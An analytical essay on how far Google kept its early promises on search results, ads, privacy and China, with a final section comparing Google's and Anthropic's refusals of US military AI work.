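| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Operating income ($ million) | Operating margin | Net income ($ million) |
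|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 86.4 | 11.0 | 12.7% | 7.0 |
| 2002 | 439.5 | 186.5 | 42.4% | 99.7 |
| 2003 | 1,465.9 | 342.5 | 23.4% | 105.6 |
| 2004 | 3,189.2 | 640.2 | 20.1% | 399.1 |

These figures come from Google's annual report for 2005. The prospectus gives lower revenue, $347.8 million for 2002 and $961.9 million for 2003, because Google at the time subtracted payments to partner websites before reporting revenue. The profits are the same in both documents.

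Share-based pay and the settlement with Yahoo account for part of the fall in Google's margin after 2002. Google recorded $229.4 million of share-based pay in 2003, over ten times as much as in 2002. Without these two expenses, the margin would have been 47 per cent in 2002, 39 per cent in 2003 and 35 per cent in 2004. Most of the remaining decline came from Google's growing business on other companies' websites, where it passed most of the money on to those companies.

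Google kept its promises about search results and made a great deal of money. It made those promises before it knew whether it would be profitable. Some of its competitors were selling inclusion in their results while the company was still losing money, and extra income must have tempted Google more then than in 2004.

### How the companies that sold placement did

Selling placement was profitable too. When Yahoo agreed to buy Overture in 2003, the law firm Pinsent Masons described Overture as the first company to make significant profits from commercial search. In 2001, Overture had more than three times Google's revenue and almost three times its net income.

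| | Google 2001 | Overture 2001 | Google 2002 | Overture 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 86.4 | 288.1 | 439.5 | 667.7 |
| Operating income ($ million) | 11.0 | 14.2 | 186.5 | 89.7 |
| Operating margin | 12.7% | 4.9% | 42.4% | 13.4% |
| Net income ($ million) | 7.0 | 20.2 | 99.7 | 73.1 |

A year later Google earned twice as much operating income as Overture on two thirds of the revenue, mainly because Google had its own audience. Most people saw Overture's listings on other companies' sites, and Overture paid those companies 58 per cent of its revenue in 2002. Traffic from two of them, Microsoft and Yahoo, generated about 60 per cent of Overture's revenue.

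Google's 2003 accounts show how much it was worth to have its own audience. Google took in $792.1 million from advertisements on its own sites and $628.6 million from those on partners' sites, and it paid partners $526.5 million. If all of that payment went to the sites displaying the advertisements, Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar earned there, compared with the whole dollar on its own sites.

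The comparison with Overture is therefore better evidence of the value of having users than of the value of refusing payment. By 2002 Google and Overture had quite similar advertising businesses. Both sold short text listings by auction and supplied them to other websites. But Overture had no popular search engine of its own where it could have kept payment from influencing the unpaid results.

Yahoo is a better comparison because it did have a large audience. It told investors in a filing that commercial sites could pay for better placement in its web directory, and that in March 2003 it had bought Inktomi, which sold paid inclusion. In December 2004 Yahoo still attracted 31.9 per cent of US search engine users, not far behind Google's 34.7 per cent, Computerworld reported. A search company could therefore sell paid inclusion and remain a strong competitor. The figures don't show how users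 felt about the practice, because many people visited Yahoo for email, news or other services and may have searched there out of convenience.

AltaVista fits the optimistic story better. It claimed to handle about 20 million queries a day in November 1997, when Google was still a university project. It was one of the companies in Commercial Alert's complaint, and in February 2003 Overture agreed to buy its business for only $140 million. But AltaVista might have lost its users to Google's better results whether or not it accepted payments.

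### Better ranking, distribution and timing

Google's ranking was good before the company had any advertising to keep separate from its search results. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own home page in the top ten results for its name. The top result for "Bill Clinton" on one popular search engine was a joke of the day, while Google's prototype returned pages from the White House.

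Brin and Page attributed much of the difference to PageRank. It treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from important pages. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)],

where d is a number between 0 and 1 that they usually set to 0.85. Suppose two pages link to A. The first has a PageRank of 4 and two links, so it passes on 2. The second has a PageRank of 1 and ten links, so it passes on 0.1. Page A's PageRank is 0.15 + 0.85 × 2.1, or about 1.94, and nearly all of it comes from the more important page. Google combined this score with how well a page's text, and the text of links pointing to it, matched the query.

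Brin and Page admitted that they had not run a proper user study and that their judgement of Google's results was subjective. Google's later growth suggests that many people agreed with them. It is hard to tell how much of that growth came from the quality of the results and how much from the company's standards, because each made the other more valuable. A search engine with poor results has little to lose by selling the top places, but Google's ranking was its main advantage, and selling places in it would have made the results worse.

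Google also relied on deals with other companies to distribute its search engine. Page recalled that Google once briefly shut down its own search site to serve Netscape, a new partner that had underestimated how many searches its users would make. That meant turning away Google's own users, whom it called its first priority, for the sake of a distribution deal. By 2005 Google also had agreements with AOL, Ask.com, Apple and Mozilla.

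Overture was losing such deals. Its US agreements with AOL, EarthLink and Ask Jeeves ended during 2002, and it expected to pay partners 63 to 64 per cent of revenue in early 2003. In April 2003 it forecast that annual net income would fall to between $22 million and $26 million, from $73.1 million in 2002. It blamed lower income from its US listings, higher payments for traffic and the cost of its acquisitions, according to Internet News' *Overture Sees Lower Earnings* (2003). Second-quarter revenue was 74 per cent higher than a year earlier, but net income more than halved, to $7.6 million. By then Yahoo had agreed to buy the company for $1.63 billion, as Internet News' *Overture Sees Continued Search Growth* (2003) reports. Overture's difficulty was that the websites supplying its audience could demand a larger share of the money. Nothing in these accounts suggests that consumers turned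 against paid placement.

Timing helped both Google and Overture. Advertisers had spent heavily on the internet in 1999 and then cut back for a long time. Paying only for clicks suited cautious advertisers because they could see what they were getting. Between 2001 and 2002, paid clicks on Overture's listings rose from 1.4 billion to 2.2 billion, and the average price per click rose from 20 cents to 31 cents. A company that sold search advertising well in those years could grow very fast with or without Google's standards.

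Google is also a problematic example because people study it for having succeeded. If ten search companies refused payment for their results, ten accepted it, and one in each group became rich, refusing would have made no difference to a company's chances. But anyone who looked only at the rich company that refused might conclude that refusing made it rich. To estimate the effect, we would need to know how many companies made similar promises and failed, which is hard to find out because failed start-ups rarely leave a prospectus.

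### How far Google's record supports the optimistic case

Some evidence supports the claim that high standards earn trust. Google said in 2004 that its brand had become well known almost entirely through word of mouth from satisfied users. People also cared about paid placement once they heard of it. In the Consumers Union survey, 80 per cent thought it important for a search engine to disclose that it took payment for prominence. But users may have recommended Google simply because it found what they were looking for. The founders believed that talented people joined because Google let them change the world, which is plausible. But those people also received share options in a company that was about to go public, so we cannot tell how many would have come for the principles alone.

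Google's advertising gives firmer evidence that serving users well brings in revenue. Advertising revenue grew in 2004 and 2005 mainly because people clicked on more advertisements; the average price per click mattered much less. Google credited the relevance of its results and advertisements. More users and partner sites would also have increased clicks, but the auction clearly explains how relevance made money. There is no equally direct evidence that refusing to sell inclusion brought in revenue.

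Whether Google gained financially by refusing to sell inclusion depends on how much more it could have earned from each user by selling it and how many users it would have lost. Nobody outside Google could observe either number. If selling inclusion raised income per user by a fraction r, Google would have broken even if it lost a fraction r/(1 + r) of its users. That break-even loss is 4.8 per cent of users if income per user rises by 5 per cent, and 16.7 per cent if it rises by 20 per cent.

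The Consumers Union survey found 30 per cent of internet users less inclined to use a search engine that disclosed such payments. If a quarter of them had left Google and nobody had joined, Google would have lost 7.5 per cent of its users. Selling inclusion would then have had to raise income per user by more than 8 per cent to increase total income. Google quite possibly earned at least as much by refusing, especially while it was still winning users from competitors, but the evidence does not establish this.

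The optimistic case requires that rivals without the standard not drive Google out of business, and in these years they did not. They could not easily undercut Google because search was already free. They could have offered websites more money for traffic, but Google earned enough from its ad auction to compete for those deals too. After buying Inktomi and Overture, Yahoo replaced Google's search technology with its own in 2004, but Google's revenue still more than doubled that year.

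## What happened to Google's promises on search, advertising and China

Google still tells users that nobody can buy a higher place in its unpaid search results, but it has dropped or loosened several other early commitments. The optimistic argument depends on a company keeping its standards even after it could profit by dropping them. Google's later record is a good test of this because the company became so dominant.

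### Paid inclusion in shopping search

Google broke one of its 2004 promises outright. It had told investors in its prospectus that users could trust Froogle's results because merchants did not pay to be included. On 31 May 2012 Google announced that the service, by then called Google Product Search, would become Google Shopping and would charge merchants. It finished the change in the United States on 17 October. Google had previously listed retailers for free, mostly in order of relevance or price. The Los Angeles Times' *Google gives edge to paid advertisers in its shopping business* (2012) reported that retailers' payments would now influence the results, and described the change as a bid for more revenue.

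Google (2012) gave a different reason, that a commercial relationship with merchants would produce better and more up-to-date product data. This is partly plausible, because a shop that pays for each click loses money when it advertises sold-out products, and so has a reason to keep its listings accurate. But Google could have required accurate data without charging merchants, and shoppers no longer saw products from merchants who would not pay.

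Google also denied reversing its policy. It said, in a statement reproduced in TechYes' *Google product search shopping paid inclusion*, that "paid inclusion" had historically meant paid results that looked the same as unpaid ones, whereas Google would label its paid results. Search Engine Land's *On Google Earnings Call, Google Ignores FTC Definition Of “Paid Inclusion”* (2012) objected that the FTC defined the term differently. In any case, the 2004 promise was about whether Google charged merchants, which labeling does not change.

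One of the first commenters on Google's *Building a better shopping experience* (2012), the post announcing the change, wrote that he had lost a large chunk of his "Google feel good" feeling. Whether or not many others felt the same, Google's revenue still grew by about a fifth a year.

Google does not publish its income from Shopping, but there are signs that it is large. At an antitrust trial in 2023, a Home Depot witness said the retailer spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Google advertisements, and more on product listings than on text advertisements, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

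Google partly restored the old policy in April 2020, when it let merchants list products free in its Shopping tab again while still selling the most prominent positions. It said it was speeding up existing plans in order to help retailers during the pandemic. It also had a commercial reason, because a shopping search engine with few products would have struggled to win back people who had turned to Amazon. A Bank of America study that year found that 58 per cent of people who wanted to buy something online searched Amazon first, and only 25 per cent started with Google.

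### Labels, personal data and the motto

Google has kept its promise to label advertisements, but for years it made the labels less conspicuous. It once put a coloured background behind the advertisements above its results. The colour became paler, and in 2013 Google began replacing it with a small yellow "Ad" label. The label turned green in 2016, the same colour as the web addresses beside it, and in 2020 it became plain black text on desktop computers. Google generally said these changes made the page simpler or easier to scan.

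In a 2013 letter to search engines, the FTC said advertisements had become harder to distinguish from other results and recommended clearer shading or borders. Google did not go back to shading. It responded faster to public complaints after it put small website logos next to unpaid results on desktop computers, which made those results look more like advertisements. It withdrew the logos in January 2020, within about two weeks. In 2022 it replaced "Ad" with "Sponsored" in bold on a separate line, which was arguably clearer. Google has not said how much any of these designs earned, although it tests such changes and would have a good idea.

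Google changed its policy on personal data more abruptly. It had bought DoubleClick, which tracked people across websites to show them advertisements, for $3.1 billion. Google promised in its privacy policy not to combine DoubleClick's tracking data with information that identified a person unless that person opted in. In June 2016 it deleted this promise and said instead that it might link people's activity on other websites to their personal information, depending on their account settings. Existing users had to agree first, but Google switched the setting on by default for new accounts. It said the update reflected the way people now used several devices.

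This broke no promise in the 2004 prospectus, but it fit poorly with Page's argument that Google had to protect privacy or lose its users. The trial gave some evidence on whether Google worried about losing them. In one survey, 74 per cent of users wanted Google to keep their data for less than a year, and 49 per cent wanted a month or less. Google kept it for 18 months by default. A Google witness said the company wanted more than a year of data to capture seasonal patterns, that 13 months "felt like a really weird number", and that 18 felt a little better.

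DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not keep such histories, had only about 2 per cent of the US market after more than a decade. The US District Court for the District of Columbia thought this might simply mean that people would accept less privacy in return for better search. It also considered evidence that Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, had cautioned his team against hurrying to match DuckDuckGo's privacy features without a business case. The judge saw nothing improper in that, but a company that maximises shareholder value would treat privacy the same way, adopting protections when they pay for themselves.

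In spring 2018 Google moved "Don't be evil" from the opening of its code of conduct to the last line, alongside an instruction to employees to speak up if they saw something wrong. Because the move neither earned nor saved any money, it is weak evidence of the decline that many people saw in it.

### Leaving China

Google's withdrawal from China is the clearest case of the company giving up income for a principle, although it had first compromised that principle. In January 2006 it opened google.cn, a Chinese search engine that left out results the government wanted to suppress. Google admitted that filtering compromised its mission, but argued that offering no usable service to a fifth of the world's population would compromise it more. It told users when it had removed results, and kept Gmail and its blogging service out of China so that the authorities could not demand data from them.

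On 12 January 2010 David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, announced that hackers in China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He said Google was no longer willing to censor its results, and that this might mean closing google.cn. In March Google began sending google.cn users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, which the Chinese authorities could block.

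Analysts at the time estimated Google's annual revenue in China at between about $300 million and $600 million, only 1 to 2 per cent of its total, so the immediate cost was small. The long-run cost was probably much larger. Google had about a third of the Chinese search market and Baidu had nearly 60 per cent. Baidu's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in 2010 to $5.3 billion in 2013. If Google had kept its share and earned as much from each user as Baidu did, it would have made roughly $3 billion in China in 2013, or about 5 per cent of its revenue.

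Google might not have kept that share, though. The government favoured domestic companies, had repeatedly blocked Google's services and could have made it harder for the company to operate. The hacking also gave Google a security reason to reduce its presence. So the expected loss was smaller than $3 billion a year, and a company that cared only about money might conceivably have left too. But most large technology companies in the same position stayed, and few investors would have recommended leaving the country with the most internet users in the world.

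Google later considered returning to China. In August 2018 the news website The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a project begun in 2017 to build a censored search app for the country. The app would have blocked websites and searches about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying that the project raised urgent ethical issues and that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work.

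Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, defended the project as an exploration. He said Google could answer well over 99 per cent of queries under Chinese rules, which was close to the argument the company had made in 2006. In December 2018 he told Congress that Google had no plans to launch "right now". In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

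Google never launched the app, so its refusal held, though it seems to have held partly because someone told the press about the project. Page and Brin still controlled most of Alphabet's votes while Google was developing Dragonfly, so outside shareholders did not force it on them.

### The code yellow of 2019

Google could leave China, which was a separate market, but in its main business the conflict between serving users and earning money came up every quarter. On 5 February 2019 two advertising executives, Jerry Dischler and a colleague who signed himself Shiv, declared a "code yellow" for search revenue, Google's term for an internal emergency that takes priority over other work. The announcement appears in *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), an email exchange that the US Justice Department used at the antitrust trial.

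Dischler wrote that Google was likely to end the quarter significantly behind, and gave three causes:

- People were making fewer searches than forecast, especially on desktop computers. Google's Chrome browser might be partly responsible.
- Changes designed to raise revenue were slightly behind the previous year's schedule.
- Some advertisers and industries were spending less, including US financial services and car companies.

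The emergency would end once revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the team was on course to meet its targets for launching changes that raised revenue. None of the conditions concerned the quality of search. Dischler asked the recipients not to pass the message on, partly because "we also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue". Yet he sent it to Ben Gomes, who ran search, among others, and asked for someone from the search team to help find out why growth had slowed.

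In *Getting ridiculous*, another email thread from the trial, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019), who all worked on search, had been arguing about this kind of request for several days. Finance staff wanted them to commit to more daily users in Germany and the United States, and they also faced a proposed company goal of 2 per cent more commercial searches. Shashi Thakur refused to commit to a precise number of users and added, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

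Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. If visitors find what they need quickly, they look at fewer products on each trip but come back more often. A better search engine might get people to an answer with fewer searches, which would leave fewer chances to show them advertisements. Brin and Page had pointed out this conflict in 1998. Thakur thought efficiency would pay off in the long term, but a target for the number of searches this year would discourage it.

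Nick Fox agreed that search should keep its own approach, though he understood the complaint from the advertising side. Revenue depended on both the number of searches and what each search earned, and the advertising team controlled only the second. He said that team's methods had produced two and a half screens of advertisements on some mobile searches, "but also strong revenue growth".

Gomes replied early on 6 February that search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate why people were searching less, but not to help recover lost revenue. He thought his team was becoming more involved with advertising than was good for "the product and company", and worried that they were thinking only about growth.

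Google ended the code yellow in mid-March, according to The Star's report from the trial, *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads*. Raghavan, who then ran advertising, praised the engineers but told Gomes that the number of searches was still weak and would need "drastic steps". Gomes drafted a reply, which he never sent to Raghavan, saying that the search team could easily increase the number of searches by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. He testified that Google would never do this. The two men later agreed to stop using the number of searches as a target. Gomes left his post about a year later, and Raghavan took over search as well as advertising.

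In response to the emails, a Google spokesman said that "the organic results you see in search are not affected by our ads systems". Nothing in either email thread contradicts him. The people writing argued about targets and staff time, and none proposed ranking a page higher because it would earn more money.

The emails show that Google had moved far from its founders' promise to put the long term first. In 2019 it reassigned engineers from search and Chrome because a single quarter might be weak.

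### Higher prices for advertisers

Google could also make up a shortfall by charging advertisers more. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the company changed its advertising auction to meet revenue targets, and made such changes its top priority during code yellows. Google aimed to increase search revenue by about 20 per cent a year, and came close almost every year between 2010 and 2018.

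By this time the auction gave each advertisement a score:

score = bid × predicted click-through rate − β,

where β is an estimate of how much the advertisement would put people off clicking on advertisements in future. Google therefore still had a financial reason to avoid irritating its users. But it also controlled other settings. One of them, which Google called squashing, raised the predicted click-through rate of the runner-up and so made the winner pay more to stay ahead.

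Suppose the top advertiser bids $3.00 a click and Google expects 10 per cent of people to click, while the runner-up bids $1.00 with an expected rate of 6 per cent. Ignoring β, the scores are 0.30 and 0.06, and the winner has to pay just over $0.60 a click to keep first place. If Google treats the runner-up's rate as 8 per cent, the winner pays just over $0.80. Users see the same advertisement in the same place, and Google earns a third more from each click.

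In 2019 Google introduced a different method, which sometimes swapped the scores of the top two advertisers at random. An advertiser who wanted to be sure of first place had to bid far more than the runner-up. In Google's tests, revenue was still 5.74 per cent higher two months after the launch. The method weakened the auction's early link between relevance and income, because the less useful advertisement would sometimes win.

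Google also took care to keep advertisers from noticing its price rises. One internal document described a 10 per cent rise as "safe" because prices already varied that much from week to week. As in the reputation model, a change is more profitable when customers do not notice it. However, Google had made few explicit promises to advertisers, and most of these price rises did not break any.

### The experiment on search quality

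The trial also produced unusually direct evidence about how much revenue Google would lose by serving users badly. In a 2020 experiment lasting about three months, Google deliberately lowered the quality of its search results by one point on IS, its own scale based on people's ratings of the results. A Google executive testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. The US District Court for the District of Columbia reported that the experiment was associated with a fall in global search revenue of between 0.66 and 0.99 per cent.

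Judge Amit Mehta described this result in two ways. In his findings of fact, he wrote that a significant fall in quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. Later, explaining why Google had monopoly power, he wrote that it "would not lose search revenue" if it significantly reduced quality. The first description fits the figures better, because Google's search and related revenue was over $162 billion in 2022, and a loss of 0.66 to 0.99 per cent of that would be between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion a year.

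Whether that is enough to protect quality depends on what Google could gain by lowering it. If more intrusive advertising made the results this much worse but raised revenue per search by 3 per cent, a company that looked only at these numbers would make the change. For comparison, the random swapping of advertisers raised revenue by several times what the experiment cost, although the two percentages may not have the same base.

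A three-month test may also miss much of the damage. Pandu Nayak, the executive who gave the Wikipedia comparison, testified that larger cuts in quality might drive away disproportionately more people. Users may also take years to change their habits, especially if they first have to find a better search engine.

In May 2025, Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who has worked on ranking for more than 18 years, publicly objected to the judge's interpretation of the experiments, which he said he had set up. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, he said that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse and more when they improve, and that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones. He said Google ran the experiments because it was obsessed with quality, and he thought it perverse to use them to argue that the company had no reason to care about it.

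Moulton also pointed out that the quality score and the measures of growth are both noisy, so comparing them makes the connection look weaker than it is. This would matter a great deal if the estimate came from comparing many small changes, but it matters less if, as the judge described it, Google lowered quality by a known amount and then measured the effect on revenue.

He is an interested party, but his first-hand account of the separation between search and advertising is useful. He said the separation was so strict that he never learned how his own experiments affected advertising revenue. That fits Google's claim that engineers do not adjust the ranking to make money. However, the 2019 emails show that his bosses did see the revenue figures.

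Judge Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the United States and rejected the government's argument that a lack of competition had stopped Google from innovating. In 2017, for example, Google found that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, delivered its first result sooner 98 per cent of the time, and started a successful project to catch up. Bing had only a few per cent of the market, and Google could apparently have lowered the quality of its search at modest cost, so fear of losing users is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

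### The monopoly ruling and the appeals

Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts with companies such as Apple, Mozilla and Samsung. Google paid them more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine. That was nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. Google was relying on much more than the word of mouth it had credited in 2004.

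*A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), argues that Judge Mehta used the wrong legal test. He asked whether Google's contracts were reasonably capable of helping it keep its monopoly. ICLE thinks he should have asked whether Bing would have done better without them, and it attributes Bing's small market share to its lower quality.

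ICLE points out that people do switch when they care enough. Bing is the default on Windows computers, but 80 per cent of searches on them go to Google. In a 2016 experiment, Mozilla made Bing the default in its Firefox browser, and Bing kept only 42 per cent of searches after 12 days, and later between 20 and 35 per cent. Google would have a strong reason to keep its standards high if users would leave it as readily, but these figures probably overstate how many would. Those users were returning to a search engine they already knew and preferred, whereas someone unhappy with Google has no equally familiar alternative.

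In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying to be the default search engine as long as the contracts were not exclusive. He also ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements. The order lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, and took effect in February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that by late May Google had not had to hand over any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified.

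Both sides have appealed. Google argues in its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026) that it won "fair and square". It says it already handled 80 per cent of US searches in 2009, before any of the conduct at issue, and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was better. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) defends the ruling and asks for a ban on payments for default status. Judge Mehta had acknowledged that such a ban could help restore competition. Both sides asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

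### Which promises lasted

Google appears to have kept its most important promise, not to sell places in its unpaid web results, for more than two decades. It did so even though it had enough market power to survive much of the public anger that breaking the promise would have caused. This is evidence that a dominant company can keep a standard.

The fact that Google kept its promise not to rank search results for revenue is weaker evidence that it would keep a standard at a lasting cost to its shareholders. Moulton defended the promise in commercial terms, saying that the people who set Google's principles understood that ranking for revenue would harm the company in the long run. If they were right, a company that maximised shareholder value would also have kept the promise.

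Google kept its commitments less reliably when breaking them earned money and users had little reason or opportunity to leave. Charging merchants for inclusion in its shopping results brought in revenue from a service that had been free, and competing shopping sites already charged. Linking browsing data to people's identities made advertisements more valuable, and most people did not read the privacy policy. Google could also make its ad labels less noticeable without removing them, so it never had to announce a change of policy.

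Google kept some of its promises even after it could profit by breaking them, but not others. The ones it kept were mostly easy to justify commercially. The main exception is China, where Google gave up a growing business in 2010 and still has not returned. But it had been willing to censor there before 2010, and it seriously considered doing so again in 2017.

### Doctorow's explanation

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, argues in *Enshittification* (2025) and earlier essays that technology companies always contained people who wanted to make more money by treating users badly. Those people used to lose the argument because users could go to a competitor, regulators could punish the company, other programmers could build tools such as ad blockers, and skilled staff could refuse to do the work or leave. As these constraints weakened, he argues, the same people began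 to win, so Google's conduct could get worse without anyone there becoming a worse person.

Much of Google's record fits this explanation. By the time of the code yellow, it had nearly 90 per cent of US searches, and Yahoo, once its closest rival, had stopped running its own index of the web. In 2013 the FTC closed an investigation into bias in Google's search results without bringing a case. Staff helped to stop Dragonfly in 2018, when technology companies were competing hard to hire them. But employees have less influence when they fear for their jobs, and Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023.

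Regulators have become more active since then, though it is unclear how much they have constrained Google. Besides the search case, the Justice Department won a ruling against Google's advertising technology business. But in September 2026 a judge refused to break it up and ordered changes to its conduct instead, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports.

The timing of some changes fits less well. Google began charging merchants in 2012, when its engineers could easily have found other jobs and Amazon was already a powerful rival in shopping. In that case competition may even have helped lower the standard, because the other shopping sites charged merchants and Google could point to them.

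Slower growth is a simpler explanation than weaker constraints or worse values. In its early years, Google could refuse some income and still meet its targets because more people were using the internet every year. By 2019, growth was harder to find. During the argument over targets, Thakur wrote, "I guess the free ride is ending", and said that finance staff were having to learn how the business worked for the first time. A company may start to drop its standards when they keep it from meeting its forecast, even if its principles have not changed.

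Knowing who made the decisions would help to tell these explanations apart. If the same executives defended a standard while Google had strong competitors and dropped it once those competitors had gone, weaker constraints would be the better explanation. If the standard changed soon after new executives arrived, with no change in competition, regulation or staff influence, a change in values would be more likely. The record on search is hard to interpret because Raghavan replaced Gomes while Google was also under pressure to grow.

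The 2019 emails show senior people in search objecting strongly. We would expect few people to object on principle if values had changed throughout the company, so at least some of the old values had survived. The objectors seem to have lacked the power to keep revenue targets away from their teams.

The best test would change one constraint and keep the same management. The closest case so far may be Google's launch of its chatbot Bard, which Judge Mehta found was a direct response to Microsoft's decision to add OpenAI's technology to Bing. It shows that a credible rival could still make Google act quickly, but competition that speeds up a product launch might not make a company keep a promise. If the data-sharing order gives Google stronger rivals in the United States, we could see whether it labels advertisements more clearly or keeps less personal data there than in comparable countries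 without such an order. If these practices improved only where rivals had grown, that would support Doctorow.

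## Turning down military work: Google and Anthropic compared

Google and Anthropic have each refused to do some work for the US military. Google refused in 2018, wrote the refusal into its rules, and removed that rule seven years later. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, makes the Claude models. It refused in 2026, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business. In 2026 the two companies faced the same customer and probably much the same demand, so they are easier to compare than most companies with different standards.

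### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly sold on the condition that Google keep their technology out of military use. Neither company published the terms, so outsiders could not hold Google to them.

Google took a public position only after its staff learned about Project Maven. The Pentagon had started the project in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage automatically, and Google supplied some of the technology. Google said the system only flagged images for people to review. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter to Pichai arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract.

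Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build:

- technology likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

He added that Google would keep working with the military on other things, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

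The immediate cost to Google was tiny. The Maven contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year, which was still only about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

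Google probably benefited from its principles. Its engineers could easily find other jobs in 2018, and losing a few dozen good ones could have cost more than the first Maven contract was worth, so the principles may have paid for themselves at first. As Google's cloud business grew, military customers became more valuable to it, and in December 2022 it won a place alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total.

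In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

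This is a serious argument. If democracies need AI to defend themselves, a company that refuses to supply it may do harm. But the argument supports working with the military, which Google already did. It does not explain why the company had to drop its promises about weapons and surveillance. The new wording is also much harder to check, because an outsider could tell whether Google had built a weapon but can hardly judge whether its due diligence was adequate.

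### Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that all his department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Google signed a new agreement with the Pentagon later that year and presumably accepted the clause.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to stop the deal. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't cave. In his own time, he wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. By his account, Google never evaluated it. He also lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google then "quietly" signed the deal.

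According to Turner, Hassabis insisted afterwards that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That may be true of the 2025 version, which contains no ban on weapons, but it is plainly untrue of the 2018 version. Turner also rejected the idea that working with Western democracies and beating China required Google to accept everything the Trump administration asked for.

Turner left, and so did a Google director, who resigned over the new contracts in June 2026 and called the decision "unavoidable", as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

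Turner considers the objection that the Pentagon would have turned down his framework even if Google had adopted it. Anthropic's experience suggests the objection is right, because the Pentagon would not accept even two exceptions. Google probably had to choose between agreeing to the clause and losing the work. Its managers could have refused, as they did in 2018, but the Pentagon would have been a much more determined customer than it was then.

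### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a military supplier before the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

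Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for its commercial customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

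A company seeking to maximise shareholder value could also make the argument about reliability, since a supplier whose product kills the wrong people may lose customers and face lawsuits. The argument about surveillance is harder to explain commercially.

Anthropic could not enforce either restriction. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon, it could not see how the military used the model, change it or switch it off. The restrictions Anthropic was defending were contract terms, and it relied on the Pentagon to observe them.

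On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

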